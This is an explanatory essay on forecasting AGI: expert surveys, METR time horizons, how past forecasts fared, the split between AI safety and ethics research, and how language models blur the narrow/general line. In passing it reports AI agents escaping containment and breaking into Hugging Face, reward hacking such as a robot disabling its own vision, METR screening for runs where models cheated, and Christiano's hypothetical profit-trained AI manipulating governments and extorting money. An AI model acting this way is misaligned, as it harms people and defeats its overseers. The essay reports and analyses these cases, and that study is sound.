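The 2023 respondents put full automation, as the survey defined it, 69 years later than HLMI, though the dates in the two columns should be almost the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too.

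Slow adoption does not explain the gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 survey, quotes the instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. Individual researchers did not contradict themselves either, because AI Impacts gave the two questions to different participants. Chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain such a large gap, since 774 people answered the question about full automation.

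The earlier questions may be responsible. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a very difficult job will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the word "task". But this is a guess, because the wording and the earlier questions changed together, so the survey cannot separate their effects.

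Some of the precision also comes from the analysis. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that the analysts then fit a curve to each person's points and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed years instead of naming the years themselves. If one of them gave full automation a 20% chance by the last year on the form, their 50% date comes entirely from the curve.

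In the same month, AI researchers forecast HLMI for 2047 and full automation for 2116. A government that expected the first date to matter would have reason to hurry, but it could leave the matter to its successors if it planned around the second. The surveys are more useful for showing how answers to the same question change over time. The forecast for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

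The definitions in these surveys are easily confused. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, correctly reports the gap of more than 69 years, but it describes HLMI in that survey as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical human. That is Müller and Bostrom's definition, which is far easier to meet than the survey's own standard of outperforming people at everything.

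### Dating an effect instead of an ability

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who was then deciding how Open Philanthropy should spend money on AI risk, proposed forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A collection of narrow systems could qualify if it changed the world enough, and a fully general system might not if it cost too much to run. The definition avoids arguments about what counts as general. Its drawback is that people may not be sure the change is happening until it is well under way.

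*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) measured AI progress by the share of people's paid tasks that AI could feasibly automate. People surveyed at three AI conferences in 2018 gave a median estimate of 21.5% at the time, rising to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. They gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks in 25 years and 99% of them in 50 years.

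Respondents thought machines could probably do 90% of paid work by about 2043 and 99% by about 2068, so they expected the last nine percentage points to take as long as everything before them. Someone who wanted a single date for general AI might reasonably choose 2068 and so overlook the 90% forecast.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried in 2020 to forecast transformative AI without relying on expert opinion about dates. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, then when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. She based the first estimate on comparisons with biology. If a human brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a person takes about 10^9 seconds to grow up and become skilled, a lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. At the other extreme, reproducing all the computation in animal nervous systems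 over evolution would take around 10^41. She gave most weight to estimates between these, which assumed neural networks of roughly the brain's size and varied in how much experience the networks would need.

For the second step, Cotra projected the falling price of computation, improvements in training methods and growth in spending. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved her personal estimate to about 2040. The method's assumptions are easy to inspect, so a critic can change one and see how the date changes. But the two extremes differ by a factor of 10^17, and biology provides no way to tell where in that range the right answer lies.

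More recent surveys often ask about particular abilities. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults and 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Anthropic ran the survey, and its employees have both a stake in rapid progress and a closer view of it. Still, people can check these predictions in 2030 without first deciding what general intelligence is.

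### METR's time horizon

The most influential measure of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

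1. METR collects over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score.
2. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For some tasks METR has to rely on an expert's estimate.
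3. It gives a model the tools it needs, runs it six times on each task, and checks for runs in which the model cheated.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. It reads off the length at which the predicted chance is 50%. This is the model's time horizon.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 1. Its predicted chance is 67% on a one-hour task and 33% on a four-hour task. To reach 80%, the tasks would have to be as short as 30 minutes, so the same model can look much less capable to someone who needs reliable results.

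A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

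In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the best models would have reached about six hours by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models instead reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and they put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

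The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A model with a measured horizon of 12 hours might have a true horizon of five hours, or 28. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

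METR's measure captures depth in one family of tasks but little about breadth. Most of its tasks are technical, start from complete instructions and end in a result that a program can score. Employees, by contrast, often have to rely on years of knowledge about a company, persuade colleagues, or work out what the customer really wants. METR warns that its two-hour tasks are closer to two hours of work for a new contractor than for someone who knows the project. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. METR found similar exponential growth there but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

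The November update added some open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one test in which models had to design new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. A model can therefore complete a programming task that would take a person more than a day and still do poorly at deciding which task is worth doing.

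Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even technical work inside AI companies looks very different from the trend. He compared data on actual use at OpenAI and Google with time horizons that others had estimated from models' scores on a composite of many benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison shows how risky it is to convert a time horizon into a date for automating whole jobs, but because the estimated horizons were extrapolations, it does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

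### What recent forecasts are dates for

Forecasters in November 2026 still gave very different dates, partly because they were forecasting different things. According to the news site Digg, Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50% and gave 65% as a provisional figure. By that he means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task people typically can, so the standard is an ordinary person.

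Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave 2040 as his median for full automation in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). His date is compatible with Legg's, because machines could do an ordinary person's desk work years before they could replace every surgeon and plumber. For physical work, Erdil expects that robots at the end of 2027 will be folding laundry at roughly human speed.

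In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel forecasts two milestones. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He then expects this to speed up progress so much that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best experts in every field. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away.

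Patel's second milestone depends heavily on his first, and the forecasters really disagree about this link. Kokotajlo considers it slightly more likely than not that AI research will become fully automatic in 2027. He puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. Erdil doubts that AI systems could keep finding large improvements with a roughly fixed supply of computers and data. Both probabilities are for the same event, so a better definition of AGI would not bring the two forecasts closer.

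Patel argues that AI research suits current systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, but AI companies mostly want to know which training method works best, and they can test that by experiment. He cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. This is good evidence that AI already speeds up research but weaker evidence that AI can do all of it, particularly because METR's staff did not find the evaluations that models designed useful.

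Paul Christiano forecasts something closer to the danger itself. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance that within a year there will be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Such a system might still be unable to do some human jobs. Christiano's forecast also depends on how well governments defend themselves, which no test of a model's abilities can measure.

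### How past forecasts did

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

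The biggest forecasting errors were in mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers. In August 2025 Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on it by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In the December 2024 round of the survey that Grace and colleagues began, the median forecast of over 1,000 researchers was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar award for each. OpenAI's AI solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast.

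Other forecasts were also too slow, but by less. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and Todd agrees they were right.

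A few forecasts erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70–90% and still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

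Forecasts by Cotra, who now works at METR, show how hard it is to correct for past errors. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year as her median, with a range of about 15 to 40. By March she considered this much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to her original median, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

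Todd's scoring is most convincing about mathematics and programming, where progress is easy to measure and has been unusually fast. He chose which forecasts to include, many of them his own, and 18 months is a short time. His results do not show that people are underestimating progress as much in work that nobody can score automatically.

### Too little warning or too much time

Anyone who pictures AI crossing a single line may expect nothing alarming beforehand. Some people did expect very little warning, especially those who thought takeoff would be sudden, but many sceptics expected plenty. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most conservative colleagues would have agreed that warning signs would come first, such as AI agents escaping from containment and working together to hack websites, or AI solving Millennium Prize problems. In *The Age of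 Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he observes that these things have now happened.

The distinction may have done more harm to how people respond to warnings. Someone who believes that only AGI is dangerous can dismiss any incident involving a system that is not AGI. Aaronson complains about people who ask to be woken when AI does some impressive thing, then name another once it has. His complaint matches a common experience in arguments about AI, but it is one person's impression, and people may stay calm for other reasons.

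There is better evidence that forecasters have overestimated how long AI progress would take, at least recently. It is much less clear that the distinction between narrow and general AI caused this. The forecasts that Todd scored were mostly about benchmarks, revenue and time horizons, which forecasters could predict without imagining AGI, and they were still too slow. Todd attributes his own errors to being unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and to not fully appreciating that a benchmark score rising from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one rising from 10% to 20%. Single-date forecasts have also been too early, as when Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

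The surveys of AI researchers come closer to testing the effect of the question, since a change of wording and context moved the forecast date by decades. But HLMI and full automation are both all-or-nothing conditions. Researchers could test whether such conditions make people expect more time by asking one randomly chosen group when AI will do everything and another when it will reach each of several lower levels, then asking both how soon governments should act.

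People can also overestimate how much time they have by misreading an accurate forecast. If machines will first beat humans at every task in 2047, a government that treated that year as its deadline for preparing would be assuming that dangerous abilities, such as hacking, will arrive last.

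## How the distinction divided researchers

Many of the experts who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey came from a conference on AGI. People who studied general intelligence had their own conferences because most AI researchers in the 2000s did not take the subject seriously. Research on the dangers of AI later divided in a similar way, between people who studied the harm that existing systems were doing and people who studied systems that nobody had built yet.

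### A fringe with its own conference

Legg told MIT Technology Review that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe". When he and his colleagues started DeepMind in 2010, they still met a lot of eye-rolling at conferences. Pioneers may exaggerate the opposition they faced, but other people remember it the same way. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalls that AGI used to be a dirty word. Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, says he thought the idea was loony.

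Goertzel explains how this changed in the same article, Heaven (2025), *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*. He thinks his book on AGI alone might have had no lasting effect. But in 2008 he helped set up an annual conference, often coordinated with one of the big mainstream AI meetings, and more students came each year. A journal followed in 2009. Legg took the term to DeepMind, which Goertzel believes was the first mainstream company to talk about AGI.

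Goertzel's other explanation is that believers in AGI knew rich people. He once spent a day trying to "drum AGI into" the investor Peter Thiel's head. Yudkowsky was also telling Thiel that AGI would kill everybody. Yudkowsky reportedly introduced Thiel to DeepMind's founders, and Thiel became one of the company's first big investors. Thiel and Elon Musk later helped to set up OpenAI. So the people who feared AGI and the people who wanted to build it had some of the same contacts, mostly outside academic AI.

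The new label also annoyed people who were not working on AGI. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology who was doing AI research at the time, calls it "a pejorative" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* She thinks it arbitrarily separated researchers whose work supposedly mattered from those supposedly wasting their time on small problems. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains the label more kindly, as an attempt by people frustrated with projects like Deep Blue to return the field to its original aim.

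Both can be right, because a group that names itself after the field's original ambition implies that the others have given it up. Goertzel had rejected "weak AI" as rude, but "narrow AI" is only slightly more polite. Bryson also points out that some of the narrow work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped AI advance, and DeepMind itself spent years on Go.

### Overpopulation on Mars

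Researchers who studied AI's effects on society divided in much the same way. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) calls the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists studied systems already in use, such as software for predicting crime or diagnosing disease, and worried about bias, privacy and accidents. Nearly all of these systems were narrow. Futurists worried mainly about AGI and superintelligence.

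Baum (2016) reported that many people in AI had reacted badly to the attention superintelligence was getting. He quoted Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, who called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

Ng made the best-known remark of this kind in February 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He accepted that either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he didn't yet know how to do anything productive about it. He was more worried about jobs. He repeated both the comparison and the concern about jobs at a conference a year later, according to Higginbotham (2016), *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your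 Job*.

Ng thought human-level AI was far away and would need significantly different algorithms. His evidence was that English-to-Chinese translation systems had been trained on nearly all the existing texts that appeared in both languages, far more than any person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people. He was right that machines learn much less efficiently than people, but translation systems have become good anyway, partly by training on even more text. He also spoke of AI becoming "evil" or sentient, but the risk argument requires neither.

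His point about productive work was harder to dismiss in 2015, when even someone who expected AGI within decades might have struggled to name an experiment worth doing about it.

### Safety research on existing methods

A list of such experiments appeared in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They thought that discussing accidents in terms of superintelligent agents was unnecessary and could lead to speculation that lacked precision. Instead, they imagined a robot that cleans an office, and described five ways it could go wrong:

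- It knocks over a vase because going round the vase would take longer (a negative side effect).
- It earns rewards for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision (reward hacking).
- It has to throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it cannot ask someone about every object (a problem of scalable oversight).
- It tries out different ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
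- It moves to a factory, where habits it learned in the office are dangerous (distributional shift).

To prevent side effects, a designer might penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, but then the robot would have a reason to stop people from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, so that the penalty covers only changes the robot caused. This works better, but standing still can also cause harm, for example if the robot is carrying something heavy. Amodei and colleagues suggested that a robot might learn the penalty from many tasks, since painting robots and cleaning robots should both avoid knocking over furniture.

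Researchers could study these problems with existing methods, and Amodei and colleagues expected the work to help against both short-term and long-term risks. This was a good answer to Ng, because researchers could start working on reward hacking without knowing when AGI would arrive or what it would look like.

*Concrete Problems* did less to connect safety research with research on present social harms. Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on fairness, privacy and policy but treated these as separate subjects. The boundary is not always clear. For example, they proposed building a speech recogniser that could detect when it was likely to be wrong, and testing it on noisy or accented speech. If a recogniser makes confident errors on certain accents, that is an accident in their sense, and it is also unfair to the people who have those accents.

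Paul Christiano, who had worked on *Concrete Problems*, argued in November 2016 that researchers could use existing methods to study AGI too. His interest was alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. He asked what would happen if somebody built "prosaic" AGI by scaling up roughly the existing methods, without new ideas about how intelligence works. If that was possible, researchers already knew roughly what kind of system they would have to align, so they had no reason to wait. He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He also thought that alignment work would matter most if AGI came soon, and that an early AGI was especially likely to be prosaic.

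His example was an automated company that developers train by rewarding it for profit. It might sell cheaper goods than its human competitors, but it might also manipulate governments or extort money if that paid better. Its shareholders would benefit only as long as they controlled its computers and its reward.

Some researchers at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably impossible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that it is very hard to be sure nobody will ever solve a problem. He added that if this one had no solution, developers needed to know, because they would then have to agree not to build such systems.

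His bet on existing methods has turned out well, because language models became broadly capable mostly through greater scale. He was less accurate about training. He expected it to consist mainly of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but developers first trained language models to predict text and used rewards later.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

By 2019 some researchers were arguing that the two sides should never have been so separate. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, pointed out that the policies and collaborations people develop for today's systems could affect how they deal with later ones. They also thought people working on present harms could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

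Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels themselves, which they thought mixed up four different questions:

| Question | "Near-term" | "Long-term" |
|---|---|---|
| How advanced is the AI? | Current systems | Much more advanced systems, such as AGI |
| When do the effects occur? | Now or soon | Far in the future |
| How certain are they? | Fairly well understood | Speculative |
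| How severe are they? | Any scale | Especially large |

The answers to all four questions are matters of degree and can vary independently. An existing narrow system could increase inequality for generations, or gradually change what people expect to keep private. In these cases the AI is near-term but its effects are long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone worked on such cases because they thought researchers had neglected them.

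The labels also led people to argue against claims nobody had made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni criticised Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom mostly disagreed about whether working on the problem now was important and likely to help.

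Clearer labels cannot settle everything, because some of the disagreement is moral. A person who believes that the worst-off people alive today have the strongest claim to help will probably choose to work on unfair algorithms, regardless of arguments about the probability of extinction. *Bridging the gap* therefore proposed borrowing the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons.

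### Testing the charge of distraction

The argument intensified after the release of ChatGPT. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Soon afterwards, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

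*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of existential risk from AI makes the public less concerned about present harms, using three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 3,000 divided equally between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

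Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Reading about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the critics were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Compared with the control group, they changed as follows:

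| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so a few were likely to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42 in the second study, the only result that supports the critics, narrowly missed the usual cut-off, with a p-value of 0.051, and did not reappear in the larger third study. In every group of that third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

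This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about biased algorithms. It is much weaker evidence about the distraction critics often mean, which is of money, researchers and government attention. Unlike a foundation awarding grants, participants did not have to choose between dangers and could rate them all highly. The experiments also measured people's opinions just after they had read the headlines, not after years of news coverage. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomes the result and treats claims that one worry crowds out another as usually false, though this may be true of public opinion without being true of budgets.

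### Objections to AGI as a goal

Other critics object to the goal of building AGI, not just to worrying about it. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that any account of AGI includes a view of what technology should be for. OpenAI's charter, for instance, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A company chose this standard, and it is based on paid work, so looking after one's own children does not count. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think a definition can depend on values without being flawed, but that people can legitimately dispute the choice of values.

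Several critics also think the goal is misleading. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in people or machines, because abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners. She calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". Hoes and Gilardi cite the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna for the argument that stories about extinction suit technology companies and draw attention away from documented harms.

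AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Yudkowsky's part in DeepMind's early funding gives this claim some support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. That is only Altman's opinion, and the companies might have found other investors, but warnings about AGI clearly made some people want to build it.

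The best reply to the charge that AGI is an illusion is to define AGI by what a system can do. Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind defends a definition of this kind as practical and empirical, because researchers can apply it without agreeing on how intelligence works. A machine could do most of the work that people do at a computer even if Gopnik is right that no mind can be good at everything. The philosopher Shannon Vallor told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that there was no real evidence that AGI was coming. But Aaronson notes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. That result and the broad abilities of current models together make Vallor's claim difficult to defend, although success in mathematics does not by itself make a system general.

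This reply does not answer the objection from Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, because people can reasonably object to a company trying to build a machine that replaces most office workers even if the company could build it.

### Whether the two sides have merged

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether the two sides have merged. Roytburg and Miller used keywords to classify 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. The ethics papers dealt with subjects such as fairness and accountability, and the safety papers with subjects such as alignment and robustness. Only 9.5% of the papers contained keywords from both fields.

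Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations on papers were between people in the same field, compared with about half if people had chosen partners at random. But the calculation seems to leave out many of the researchers most likely to connect the fields. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. These percentages are exactly consistent with the 83.1% if it covers only people who belong entirely to one field. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields.

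That 51% probably exaggerates how much the fields overlap, because one fairness keyword in one paper is enough to put a safety researcher in the mixed group. Roytburg and Miller avoided this problem in another measure by counting the steps between researchers through shared co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random, so the separation was real but not enormous.

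The fields had therefore not merged by 2025, when the data end. Co-authorship is an imperfect measure, since people can use each other's work without writing a paper together.

Some campaigners have a practical reason to link extinction risk with nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for organisations that try to influence public debate, argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. They found that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners who fear extinction may therefore talk about these harms, and could ally on policy with people who focus on them, without changing what anyone studies.

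Timing no longer separates the two sides as it did when Ng talked about Mars. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were existing systems, but they behaved in a way that futurists had worried about for years. A safety researcher who investigates the break-in is working on a present harm, as is an ethics researcher who studies biased hiring software, but the two may still have little reason to write a paper together.

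## How language models upset the distinction

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on language models, which are hard to classify as either narrow or general AI. Developers first train a language model on one narrow task, predicting how a piece of text continues, but the resulting model can translate, write programs, fill in a tax form and play unfamiliar games. In 2023 a few researchers began to say that AGI had already arrived. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI said so too, and many experts disagreed.

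### One task in training, many in use

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers train it on real text, where they know what does come next. They repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model, its parameters, to reduce

loss = −log₂ P(actual next token | the tokens before it)

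averaged over all the text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1/2, its loss on that token is 1 bit. If it gave only 1/16, the loss is 4 bits. This objective is as narrow as winning at chess, and the formula contains nothing about translation or arithmetic.

Language models get their abilities from the text they are trained on. People have written down sums, recipes, court judgments, computer programs and the same news in dozens of languages, and a model that can do what the writers were doing will predict their text better. After "48 + 76 =", a model that has only learned which symbols tend to occur together can guess that a number comes next. To put most of its probability on 124, a model must have memorised that sum or learned to add, and there are far too many possible sums to memorise.

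Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it gives a system much broader abilities. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports this view and adds that human minds work differently. People who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. In Agüera y Arcas's view, language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly.

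Users choose a language model's task by typing. Someone who wants a translation can type a few English words with their French equivalents, then another English word, and the most likely continuation is its French equivalent. The model's parameters do not change. A programmer had to write out the objects, differences and moves of the river puzzle before GPS could work on it, while a language model needs only a few lines of ordinary text. From 2022 OpenAI also trained its models on people's requests and on human ratings of the answers, so users could leave out the examples and just say what they wanted.

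### Breadth without depth or autonomy

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, showed how far this method could go. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and they trained it on about 300 billion tokens. They then tested it on dozens of tasks without changing its parameters, usually with ten to a hundred examples in the prompt.

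GPT-3 answered 71.2% of the questions on the quiz TriviaQA correctly, compared with 68% for the best earlier system, which had been trained for such questions and could look things up. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 and the best specially trained model scored 89. One of those tests requires deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 got 49.4% on it, no better than chance. It added two-digit numbers perfectly but got only 9.3% of five-digit sums right.

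GPT-3 therefore had great breadth but very uneven depth. It also had no autonomy, since it produced text in response to a prompt and then stopped.

Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, named such systems "foundation models" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can then adapt it to a wide range of tasks. The group considered the term "general-purpose model" but thought it would hide how unfinished such a model is before somebody adapts it. They also worried that hundreds of products built on the same few models would all inherit the same defects.

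Foundation models made it possible for a product to be narrow while the model underneath is general. A car dealer can use one to build an assistant that answers questions about cars, and judged by its purpose, the assistant is narrow AI. But in December 2023, visitors to a Californian dealer's website got its sales chatbot to write computer code, because the underlying model could still do it.

*A Generalist Agent* (Scott Reed and colleagues, 2022) describes a more direct attempt at breadth by DeepMind, which trained a network called Gato on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. The researchers converted words, image patches, button presses and joint movements into tokens so that a single network with 1.2 billion parameters could predict all of them. Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of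 the tasks.

GPT-3 is better evidence of generality than Gato because nobody had prepared GPT-3 for most of what people later asked it to do. Gato was trained on 604 tasks and GPT-3 was tested on only a few dozen, but Gato's training included demonstrations of each task, most of them from specialised programs. This made it rather like the Kludge AI in a single network. Reed and colleagues also tested whether this training helped Gato learn new tasks. It helped with some, but not with the Atari game Boxing.

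### The first claims that AGI had arrived

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research spent months testing an early version of GPT-4 before they published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). They invented unusual problems so that the model could not just repeat its training data. They asked it to write code that draws a unicorn, to prove in verse that there are infinitely many primes, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 did well enough for them to conclude that it could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete form of AGI.

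The paper also describes what GPT-4 could not do. Bubeck and colleagues asked for a short poem whose last line had the same words as the first in reverse order. GPT-4 wrote a first line that made no sense backwards, because it generated the poem one token at a time without planning the ending. Outsiders could not repeat the experiments exactly, because OpenAI had changed the model before releasing it.

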